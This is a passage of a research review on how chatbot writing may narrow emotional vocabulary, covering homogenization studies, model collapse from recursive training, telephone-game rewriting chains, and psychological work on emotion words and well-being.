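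Because the synonyms were chosen at random, the difference can be attributed to the chatbot. The effect held for nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a chatbot that keeps telling someone they sound "overwhelmed" might well pass that word on. But the effect may be weaker for emotion words than for near-interchangeable words like "mug" and "cup", since a person who knows they are furious may not accept "overwhelmed" as a synonym. The experiment also measured the effect after only minutes, so it did not test whether the effect lasts for months.

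### Stories, news and abstracts become more alike

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, asked whether writers have become more alike, rather than which words they use more. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. It draws on over 880,000 texts from seven datasets:

| Texts | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stories on Reddit | 318,490 | Change over time; rewriting |
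| Local news from Patch | 379,583 | Change over time |
| Abstracts of computer science preprints | 80,238 | Change over time; rewriting |
| Students' stream-of-consciousness essays | 2,348 | Personality |
| Reactions to news articles | 711, by 57 people | Empathy |
| Facebook posts | 107,798, by 2,691 people | Moral values |
| Speeches in the US Congress | by 710 speakers | Age, gender and party |

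For the first three datasets, the researchers measured the complexity of each text in five ways, none of them related to emotion. Four concern vocabulary: the type-token ratio, entropy, Simpson concentration and the number of words used only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically connected words. The researchers then calculated how much the texts from each month differed on these measures.

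To test for a break, the researchers fitted a model with the existing trend, a jump at ChatGPT's release and a change of slope afterwards:

| | Trend before the release | Jump at the release | Change of slope afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | Not significant | Not significant | Downward |
| Local news | Slightly upward | Large fall | Downward, barely significant |
| Abstracts | Downward | Not significant | Steeper, nearly three times the earlier rate |

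After the release, texts in all three datasets became more alike and, on average, more complex, much like the ChatGPT essays that Kendro and colleagues studied.

The evidence linking the decline in variation to chatbots is weaker. The researchers used a detector to estimate the share of AI-written texts and tested whether that share predicted later falls in variation. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for local news, the only dataset with a sudden drop when ChatGPT was released. Since people took up ChatGPT gradually, the sudden drop may have had another cause, such as a change in who was writing for the site. The Reddit test predicted each month from the previous 20, in a series of only 83 months, and a model that flexible can easily fit noise.

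The rewriting test is better controlled. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had three models rewrite them. The changes in variance, calculated from the published figures for two of the prompts, are:

| | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, fix grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, fix grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
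| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Rewriting usually makes texts more alike in complexity, but the effect depends on the model and the request. The study's abstract reports a statistically significant reduction in variation of 21–50%, which matches most of the table. However, Llama's grammar edits made the scientific abstracts more varied, and Gemini's rephrased stories didn't become significantly more uniform.

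The researchers then tested whether a text still revealed something about its author. They trained classifiers on the original texts and applied them to the rewritten ones. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reward a classifier for finding the right cases without raising false alarms:

| Trait | Chance | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 |
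| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 |
| Party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 |

The classifiers weren't much better than chance to begin with, so even these small drops mean that rewriting removed about 85% of their advantage over chance for age, and between about a third and a half for the other traits. The rewritten texts may still contain some information about these traits, because the classifiers had learned only from unedited writing and one trained on rewritten texts might have done better.

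After rewriting, the classifiers' errors also skewed toward judging authors to be older, male, Democratic and less empathic. The shift in apparent empathy is suggestive, but the classifiers were estimating a trait of the author, not the emotion in the text.

Only the last part of the study examined emotional words, using LIWC's categories to check known links between word use and traits. Rewriting preserved some of these links. Neurotic students used more negative-emotion words, with a correlation of 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after. Extraverted and agreeable students still used more positive-emotion words. But the links between negative-emotion words and extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness were no longer significant. In Congress, women used more negative-emotion words than men, and rewriting cut the gap from a quarter of a standard deviation to 0.09.

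A correlation can lose statistical significance without changing much. The study counts the link between loyalty and friend-related words as lost, although the correlation only fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Because LIWC only measures the share of words in each category, these results show that rewriting can make it harder to tell who uses many negative words, but not whether it reduces the variety of those words.

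### Emotional words in papers and news

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) reports the mixed results on emotion in scientific writing. Miletić and Falk compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from the older papers. If a feature distinguishes both the new papers from the old and the improved passages from the originals, chatbots are the likely cause.

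Anger-related words were more typical of the newer papers and the improved passages. Trust-related words, such as "confirm" and "support", were more typical of the older papers, but the improved passages didn't show the same pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues found that chatbots added trust-related words to student essays, so the direction of the change may depend on the genre.

Language researchers have probably not become angrier. The NRC lexicon's anger words include "arguments", which any paper might contain. The effect is also small, since 24 features together, most of them unrelated to emotion, explained only 5.6% of the variation between the two periods.

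The study's word counts show a change in evaluative language that is easier to interpret, with "good" becoming rarer and "comprehensive" more common. "Comprehensive" is more specific praise but sounds less like a personal opinion. Still, when 20 researchers in the field compared originals with chatbot-improved versions, they tended to find the improved versions clearer and more exciting.

Miletić and Falk found lower lexical diversity in the newer papers, but Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found that diversity rose in a neighbouring field, on measures that adjust for text length. They analyzed the full text of all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT, but had returned to their historical norm by 2026. Words typical of chatbots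 peaked around 2024 and then declined.

The two studies used different measures, and Miletić and Falk worked with passages of five sentences rather than whole papers, so both findings could be right. In the longer record, reading ease was already falling before anyone could use a chatbot. Researchers whose data began in 2022 might have attributed the whole decline to chatbots. Kosch and colleagues conclude that chatbots accelerated the change in style but did not start it. They measured readability, diversity and markers of the writer's stance, such as hedges, but not emotion.

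The clearest examples of emotional words becoming more common come from news. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its continuations with the real second halves. In English, "captivated" appeared in 94 of the model's continuations and one of the journalists'. In French, the counts were 64 and one for "poignant", and 129 and three for "palpable". These words convey strong feeling, so the words the model overuses in news are not all bland.

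Juzek then followed the 20 most overused words in each language through real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average change of +15.1% across all 34. Comparison words that the model neither overused nor underused fell by 4.5%. In English, the number of uses per million words changed as follows:

| Word | 2020–2021 | 2023–2024 | Change |
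|---|---|---|---|
| captivated | 1.37 | 2.34 | +71% |
| dedication | 7.40 | 12.01 | +62% |
| emphasize | 17.94 | 25.69 | +43% |
| resilience | 14.69 | 18.11 | +23% |

"Captivated" describes a feeling, while "dedication" and "resilience" usually express admiration. All three make news sound warmer, but "captivated" has increased by only about one use per million words. Someone who reads 10,000 words of news a day would see one extra "captivated" about every hundred days.

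The data also don't show who or what wrote the additional words. The collection contains shuffled sentences from a changing mix of websites, so Juzek avoids strong causal claims. The favoured words became much rarer in Persian, Japanese and Korean news, possibly because that mix changed, and a similar change could have inflated the increases elsewhere. Korean writers may still be affected, since *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) links a change of style in Korean academic writing to chatbots. The choice of model also matters, since Gemini's ranking of overused English words had a correlation of only 0.46 with GPT's.

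### The tone of AI-written pages and reviews

Much of what people read online now comes directly from chatbots. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a lower figure of one page in ten for July 2026, but more than one in three among pages published after ChatGPT's release. The estimates may differ partly because Pew reports the share of pages a detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for pages that detectors miss or wrongly flag.

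*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-written websites had positive-sentiment scores 107% higher than other websites and were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, according to The AI Brief's summary of the same title (2026). The paper found no significant evidence of a loss of stylistic diversity, according to its abstract, which is quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). The web may therefore be becoming more cheerful but not more uniform in style.

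The difference in cheerfulness may partly reflect which kinds of pages people write with AI. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites, which include a dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant, and on 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones, such as the Internet Archive and Harvard. AI text was also more common on commercial domains than on government or university ones. A restaurant's website is likely to sound cheerful whether a person or AI writes it. A fair test would compare AI-written and human-written pages for the same kind of business.

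Online reviews are also hard to interpret, because their tone depends on what the person using the chatbot wants. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) examined a real review platform and found that cheaper AI was associated with more negative reviews. It suggests that companies use AI to attack their competitors. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but that studies disagree about whether it is more positive or more negative. It also cites a study in which AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

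Reviews of scientific papers are a different genre, but those written by humans and by AI also differ clearly. *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026) sorted their sentences by function, such as asserting something, asking a question or expressing an attitude. Expressive sentences made up 2.3% of the human reviews and 0.2% of the AI-written ones. The human reviewers also asked over three times as many questions.

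Of these studies, *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) comes closest to measuring emotional range. It sorted two sets of AI-generated reviews by emotion. One set covered 14 categories and the other 9, and admiration dominated, while human reviews covered a broader variety. The human reviews also had a richer vocabulary and differed more from one another. This is evidence that the AI reviews expressed a narrower range of emotions, but not necessarily that they used a narrower range of emotional words. The researchers generated the AI reviews for the study, so the results show what a model writes on request rather than what shoppers read.

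## Whether the narrowing feeds back into later models

About a quarter of web pages now contain AI-written or AI-edited text, and developers collect much of their training data from the web. If that text has a narrower emotional vocabulary than human writing, models trained on it could learn the narrower vocabulary and produce text that is narrower still. Experiments show that repeated training on model output can reduce variety of wording, and that the size of the reduction depends heavily on how much human text remains in the training data. Nobody appears to have tracked emotional vocabulary through this whole cycle.

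### Three loops

Chatbots can influence later models through web text, tuning data and people's tastes. Chatbots' writing goes online, and developers collect it for pretraining. Developers also have a model write the example answers for instruction training, or judge which of two responses is better. Finally, people who have grown used to chatbot wording rate the next model and reward what now sounds natural to them.

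If today's chatbots rarely write "gutted", the word will appear less often in the web text used to train the next base model. During tuning, a model acting as judge may score "gutted" slightly lower than "upset", and a human rater who has read "overwhelmed" a thousand times may find "gutted" a little odd. Removing AI text from web data would address only the first problem.

### How a rare word disappears

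*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the web-text loop widely known as "model collapse". The paper describes an early stage, in which models lose rare content, and a late stage, in which the output hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample, which can miss rare content.

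Suppose "crestfallen" makes up one in 10,000 of the emotional words people write, and a model learns from a sample containing 10,000 emotional words. The chance that none of them is "crestfallen" is

> (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A model that learns only from that sample can't recover the word, and neither can any later model that learns only from its output. If the sample does include the word, the next one may still miss it. The table shows what happens if every model copies the frequencies in its sample perfectly and the next model sees nothing else:

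| Average uses in a sample at the start | Missing from the first sample | Gone after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost never |

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds the same pattern in a mathematical analysis. The time a series of models takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the process continues long enough without human text, the output eventually consists of a single repeated item.

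If half of each sample is fresh human writing, that half contains 5,000 emotional words, so a word the models have lost has a 39% chance of returning in each generation. It has only an 8% chance of staying absent for five generations in a row. On average, its share of the training data recovers to half the human level after one generation, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three.

That recovery assumes that models copy word frequencies faithfully, which a tuned chatbot may not do. Suppose each model writes "crestfallen" half as often as the word appears in its training data. Without human text, the word's share halves every generation and falls below a thousandth of its original level after ten. If half of the training data is human text, the word's share of that data settles at two-thirds of the human level, and the chatbot writes it at one-third.

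Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output. The models became clearly worse at predicting the original articles, but the decline was minor when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. Beam search itself discards unusual wording, so the losses were probably larger than ordinary sampling would cause.

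### When old text stays online

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that old web pages mostly stay online as new ones appear, so the web avoids the worst case, in which each generation's text replaces everything before it. They trained small language models on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Prediction errors grew from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

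The researchers explain the difference with a simpler statistical model. If data are replaced, every generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the nth generation adds error proportional to 1/n², because the new text is an ever smaller part of the whole. The total then stays bounded, since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

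This is good evidence that models won't become useless, but we can learn little from it about emotional words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment started from chatbot prose and couldn't show the loss of a human vocabulary. Prediction error is also an average, so losing a rare word would hardly change it. In the same study, an image model trained on accumulating pictures of faces still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. A rare word like "crestfallen" is more like the glasses than the major features, so it could disappear in the same way.

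Accumulating text also doesn't keep a word common. If each generation adds as much text as people originally wrote, and chatbots never write "crestfallen", the word's share of the total falls to a tenth of its original level after nine generations. A sample of 10,000 emotional words would then lack it 90% of the time. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites research in which text accumulated but each model trained on a sample of fixed size. Quality still declined, though slowly.

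### What counts as collapse

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they mean different things by it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase in error, a loss of all variety and a loss of rare content. In one study of image generators, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the study called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

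The theoretical results are similarly divided. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent it in well-behaved models, but also that some models collapse anyway. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing, as long as the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources.

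For emotional vocabulary, the relevant definition of model collapse is the loss of rare content. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic, but they expect some rare content to disappear and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. They also calculate that, if chance were the only cause, the number of generations before total collapse would grow with the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy. With web-scale data, developers could train trillions of models before noticing anything.

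A rough calculation for a single word supports the same conclusion. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. If one token in a hundred were an emotional word, and one emotional word in ten thousand were "crestfallen", it would appear about 15 million times, too often for a sample that large to miss it by chance. The more realistic danger is therefore that chatbots systematically avoid a word, which a larger sample would not correct.

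Averages can also hide the loss of a word. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should study what happens in a single series of models, since a developer can't afford to repeat the whole process many times. In the earlier example, the word that starts with one use per sample has vanished from 84% of series after ten generations. Its average share across all the series is still one in 10,000, because it has become more common in the few where it survives.

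### Where variety of wording falls

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety directly. They trained OPT-350M, another small model, on human-written news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. They then trained a fresh copy on the first model's output and continued until they had six generations. This table gives the percentage of three-word sequences that were distinct:

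| | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Stories | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

In stories, which have the most room for feeling, over 80% of the loss came before any model had trained on another model's text, and the next five generations added only 5.6 points. The researchers describe the decline over generations as fastest for stories, but on this measure stories lost the least after the first model. The stories' grammatical variety kept falling, from 4.23 to 1.96 on the researchers' scale, while their variety of meaning hardly changed.

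The sampling settings for stories, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, probably caused some of the first drop. Each generation then learned from text that had already lost some rare words. The experiment therefore combines the effects of recursive training with those of sampling that favors likely words, as real chatbot text often does.

When new human stories made up about a fifth of each training set, diversity fell almost as much as it did without them. Shumailov and colleagues found that 10% human text was enough to keep the damage minor, but they measured how well models predicted text, which can stay good while vocabulary shrinks.

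Diversity fell considerably faster when Guo and colleagues discarded the 20% of model-written stories that another model rated least acceptable as English. Such filters tend to favour ordinary phrasing. They might well keep "I was very upset" and discard "gutted. absolutely gutted", although nobody tested that.

*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes a different approach, which is to filter training data by origin. Detection could keep a chatbot's stories out of the data while leaving odd human ones in. It would not remove chatbot vocabulary that people have picked up and use in their own writing.

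Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested a wider range of mixtures. They ran 20 generations on social media posts and Wikipedia paragraphs, adding both human and model-written text to a growing pool each time. On a large collection of tweets, quality and diversity of meaning barely declined when models wrote one-sixteenth of the added posts. The decline was larger at an eighth and larger again at a quarter, but no worse above a half. A quarter matches the estimate for web pages, but the share in the text a developer finally trains on may differ.

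The results also depended on the source of the text. One set of Reddit posts lost both quality and diversity, while another lost little of either. In a comparison of 800 smaller collections, those with more varied wording tended to deteriorate more. Text from one domain had little effect on what models wrote in another. If that also holds for emotion, many cheerful AI-written product reviews would not necessarily change how later models write about grief in a forum post.

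Kovač and colleagues measured positivity only in the texts they started with, to see whether it predicted later loss of quality. More positive collections tended to lose slightly less quality. The researchers did not report whether the posts became more positive over the 20 generations.

### Retelling a text again and again

Experiments based on the telephone game bear more directly on emotion. One model passes a text to the next, which rewrites it and passes it on. No model is trained on the rewritten texts, so these experiments show only how repeated rewriting changes a text.

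Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six chatbots and 20 starting texts. At every step, the model had to rephrase the text, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. The researchers scored positivity from −1 to 1 with VADER and fitted a line predicting a text's final score from its initial one. From the line they calculated an "attractor", the score at which a text would stop changing. If the line were

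> final score = 0.2 + 0.6 × initial score

the attractor would be 0.5. A text that started at −0.5 would reach −0.1 after one chain and 0.14 after a second.

Rephrasing mostly preserved the spread of positive and negative texts. The looser tasks, inspiration and continuation, changed it more and had more positive attractors (the sentiment scores that texts drift toward). Compared with rephrasing, the attractor was 0.11 to 0.47 higher for inspiration and 0.09 to 0.45 higher for continuation (95% credible intervals). In the two Llama 3 models, however, scores gathered around two separate values instead of a single positive one.

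One starting text was a furious message in which a Vietnam veteran called a former friend an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After 50 rounds of continuation by GPT-3.5, the message had become a eulogy addressed to a "dear friend", and after 50 rounds of inspiration, an essay in praise of authentic relationships. Rephrasing kept the quarrel and the anger but turned the insult into a complaint about "a lack of empathy, arrogance, and insincerity".

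Perez and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of two models and found no clear shift in the attractor for positivity. This is evidence against the idea that preference tuning caused the drift toward cheerfulness, but it is weak because base models follow instructions poorly. Tuning did seem to strengthen the pull toward text without insults or rudeness.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed messages through chains of 100 steps with Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling it at each step to pass on "the important parts." Texts with different emotional intensity converged on a muted tone, and morally charged negative emotions faded most. People who read the final versions found them more polished and credible than the originals but less emotionally resonant.

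The instruction may account for much of this. A person asked to pick out the important parts of an angry letter would probably leave out some of the anger. The chains were also shortening everything. In the same study, a news story kept an average of only 8.8 of its 26 facts, losing most of the others in the first 20 steps. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) makes the opposite criticism of an earlier telephone-game study, that its accurate retelling reflected an instruction to be as accurate as possible. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts and temperature control reduce distortion.

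### How small preferences compound

In the tuning and taste loops, somebody or something chooses which model output to learn from. Even a slight preference can grow if the choice is repeated. Suppose a model writes "upset" and "livid" equally often. It produces two replies at a time, and when the words differ, raters choose "upset" 55% of the time. The next model learns only from the chosen replies:

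> new share of "upset" = p + 0.1 × p × (1 − p)

where p is its current share. The share rises from 50% to 52.5% in the first round, and reaches 73% after ten rounds and 89% after twenty, although the raters' preference never changes.

Human text limits this growth too. If half the training data in every round is human writing that uses the two words equally, the share of "upset" settles at about 52.5%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) gives a general proof that retraining a model on selected output moves it toward the selectors' preferences. The same would apply if the selector were another model, whose preferences may come partly from earlier chatbots.

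This example keeps tastes fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let tastes change, so that after each round users' preferences move part of the way toward the model's average output. Without human text, the model can end up producing a single item, with users preferring that same item. Any item can win if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and users' preferences. "Upset" might therefore win because it was ahead at the start, not because people had any lasting reason to prefer it.

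With enough human text in every round, the system always reaches the same mixed outcome, whatever its starting point. The proof may guarantee this only when less than one-sixth of the training data is synthetic, because one of its constants is greater than 6 however mild users' preferences are. In practice the mixture may be stable with a much larger synthetic share, as it is in the example with "upset" and "livid".

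Two assumptions in Wei and colleagues' model matter more than the constant. The first is that the human text never changes, but people who pick up chatbots' words also put them into the human part of the training data. The second is that people come to like wording as it becomes familiar. The studies cited in support found that AI changes people's writing and opinions, which doesn't establish that people come to prefer its wording. Signs of a backlash against "delve" and "nuanced" even suggest the opposite.

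### The lock-in argument

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, extend the worry from wording to beliefs. They imagine many people and one chatbot trying to estimate some unknown quantity. The chatbot learns from everyone's stated beliefs and reports a combined view, which each person treats as independent evidence. But it already contains that person's own belief, so people count their own opinions twice, and the chatbot then learns from their increased confidence. The group becomes certain of a false answer if

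> (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means trusting a reported belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, any weights above 0.1 are enough.

With millions of users, the condition is easy to meet if λ₁ stays the same as the group grows. If the chatbot instead averages its users, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group gets larger.

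The theorem also applies only where there is a true answer for the group to get wrong, and there is no true frequency of "livid". The double counting can still happen with vocabulary. A developer may read "overwhelmed" in a million human messages as evidence of how people naturally talk, when chatbots suggested the word to many of them. But adopting a word, unlike adopting a false belief, doesn't require giving up the alternatives, so someone can start saying "overwhelmed" and still say "livid".

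In the researchers' simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano held opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. However, the researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents had no new experiences that might have changed their opinions. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but it doesn't show that people behave this way.

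They also examined 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models for changes in the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. In a further analysis of the most active users, they found a negative effect on all six measures, but it was statistically significant on only two.

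Three dates are a small sample, and other things may have changed at the same time. A new version may also attract different requests because it is better at different tasks. To link the decline to a feedback loop, researchers would need to know that each version had learned from users influenced by earlier versions, and they can't determine that from the conversations. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomized experiments.

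### Measured, simulated and untested links

The evidence for the three loops is strongest for their separate parts:

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| AI text spreads online | Measured |
| People pick up chatbots' words | Measured for words such as "delve", not for emotional words |
| Training on model text reduces variety of wording | Measured in small models |
| Repeated rewriting changes emotional tone | Measured, but without retraining |
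| Slight preferences compound over rounds of selection | Derived mathematically |
| People come to prefer the wording they see most | Assumed in models of the taste loop |
| A loop has narrowed a later chatbot's emotional vocabulary | Untested |

A full test would involve tuning a model on ordinary raters' choices, letting people write with it for several months, and training a second model on the resulting mixture of text. A parallel series without the chatbot would show how much would have changed anyway. Researchers could measure the effective number of emotional words at every stage to see where it fell. A much easier first step would be to apply the same measure to the stories and posts that Guo, Kovač and their colleagues have already generated.

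## What people lose if emotional language narrows

There is better evidence that readers lose something when emotional language narrows than that writers do. Chatbots can remove the wording that shows how hostile or resentful a writer is. Friends may also give kind words less weight once anyone can produce them without effort. People who worry about the narrowing usually fear that writers who use fewer words for feelings will understand those feelings less well and cope with them worse. The evidence for this is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite.

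### Vocabulary and well-being

Vine and colleagues compared their 1,567 students' emotion vocabulary rates with the students' answers to questionnaires. The table gives the correlations, before and after the researchers controlled for general vocabulary and emotional tone:

| | Negative vocabulary | With controls | Positive vocabulary | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
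| Depression symptoms | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Overall health | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Students with more words for unpleasant feelings were worse off, and those with more words for pleasant feelings were slightly better off. These correlations are small. The largest, 0.17, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in neuroticism, and the link with depression disappeared with the controls. One essay is also a poor sample of a person's vocabulary, since students' rates of negative words in September and December had a correlation of only 0.18.

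The researchers had no questionnaires for their second sample, 35,385 blogs, so they inferred well-being from other words in the text. Bloggers with larger negative vocabularies wrote more about illness (0.16) and less about leisure (−0.14). Those with larger positive vocabularies wrote slightly more about leisure and achievement, but also more about illness.

Students with many words for anger and shame were not coping well, so more emotion words are not simply better for people. But the results don't show that negative words do harm. People who are often miserable may pick up more words for misery, or may think about their moods more. If distress produces the words, a chatbot that deletes them from an email does not reduce the distress.

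Words might still affect mood. In a study by Vine and colleagues, students who used more words for sadness grew sadder over 20 minutes of writing, but not angrier or more worried, and those who used more words for anger grew angrier. The researchers didn't assign anyone a vocabulary, so the students may just have been dwelling on a mood that was already building.

In *Speaking Well and Feeling Good*, Stoica, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found a somewhat stronger link for positive words. They recorded people thinking aloud, and among the 96 who also completed a well-being questionnaire, those who used more varied positive words tended to report higher well-being (a correlation of 0.23). But their list of 5,373 positive words included common words such as "have" and "get", so the result is only weak evidence about words for feelings.

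### Telling feelings apart

Emotion differentiation, or granularity, is the ability to distinguish similar feelings. The case for its usefulness is stronger than the case for a large vocabulary. *The role of emotional granularity in emotional regulation, mental disorders, and well-being* (Erbas, Gendron and Fugate, 2022) gives the example of someone who leaves a conversation with a friend feeling bad. If the person can tell that the feeling is guilt, they know to call and apologize.

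Researchers usually measure this ability by having people rate their moods repeatedly. If someone's ratings for anger, sadness and shame always rise and fall together, that person differentiates poorly. The Psychologist describes a study in which Lisa Starr and her colleagues had 233 American teenagers rate their moods four times a day for a week, using 12 negative words and five positive ones. Teenagers who differentiated well were better protected against depression, according to the University of Rochester's *Teenagers’ ability to describe negative emotions protects against depression*. *Negative Emotion Differentiation Attenuates the Within-Person Indirect Effect of Daily Stress* cites two meta-analyses that found only small links between differentiation and how well people function, but argues that the skill may matter most under stress.

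Those teenagers rated words that the researchers had supplied, so the study tested their passive vocabulary. *Putting it into words* (DeLap, Vine and colleagues, 2025) compared differentiation with active vocabulary by counting the emotion words that 241 teenagers used in interviews about stress. Teenagers with larger negative vocabularies were worse at telling negative feelings apart, and vocabulary size and differentiation were each separately linked to depression. A person who is unsure what they feel may use more words to describe it than a person who knows the feeling is shame.

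A change in emotional vocabulary would count as a harmful loss if it hid the difference between feelings. Cutting "ashamed, awful, upset and miserable" to "ashamed" narrows the message but keeps the useful word. If a chatbot instead writes "overwhelmed" for one person's shame and another's fury, it loses the distinction between them, even if each message contains as many emotional words as before.

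### Naming a feeling

Naming a feeling can reduce distress, but experiments also show that it can get in the way of other methods of coping. Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021), in *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, showed 80 people a set of 24 unpleasant pictures twice. The second time, some people just looked, some named their strongest emotion, some invented a less upsetting story about the picture (a technique called reappraisal), and some did both. Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, repeated the experiment twice, with 111 and 115 people. The table shows how much unpleasant feeling changed on a seven-point scale:

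| | Nook and colleagues | Ariely and colleagues, first | Ariely and colleagues, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Named the emotion | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Reappraised | −1.66 | −1.32 | −0.68 |
| Named, then reappraised | −0.63 | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Reappraisal worked much less well after people named their feelings. Nook and colleagues suggest that a name may "crystallize" a vague feeling and make it harder to change. In all three experiments, though, people who named and then reappraised had the same 12 seconds as people who only reappraised, so they may have run out of time. Nook and colleagues controlled for this in a further experiment and still found interference. Naming alone made no significant difference compared with looking. When Ariely and colleagues tested people again a day or two later, none of the effects remained.

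Ariely and colleagues also cite evidence that naming feelings helps, including a study of Twitter users whose negative feeling fell rapidly after they put it into words. But these studies compare naming a feeling with not naming it. To learn whether a narrower vocabulary does harm, researchers would have to compare people who say "ashamed" with people who say "bad".

### What polished text hides from readers

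Emotional words may help other people see that a writer needs help, even when using them does nothing for the writer. *Communication and Emotional Vocabulary; Relevance for Mental Health Among School-Age Youths* found that parents reported more emotional problems in young people with larger emotional vocabularies. The researchers suggest that these young people may simply have been better able to tell their parents what was wrong.

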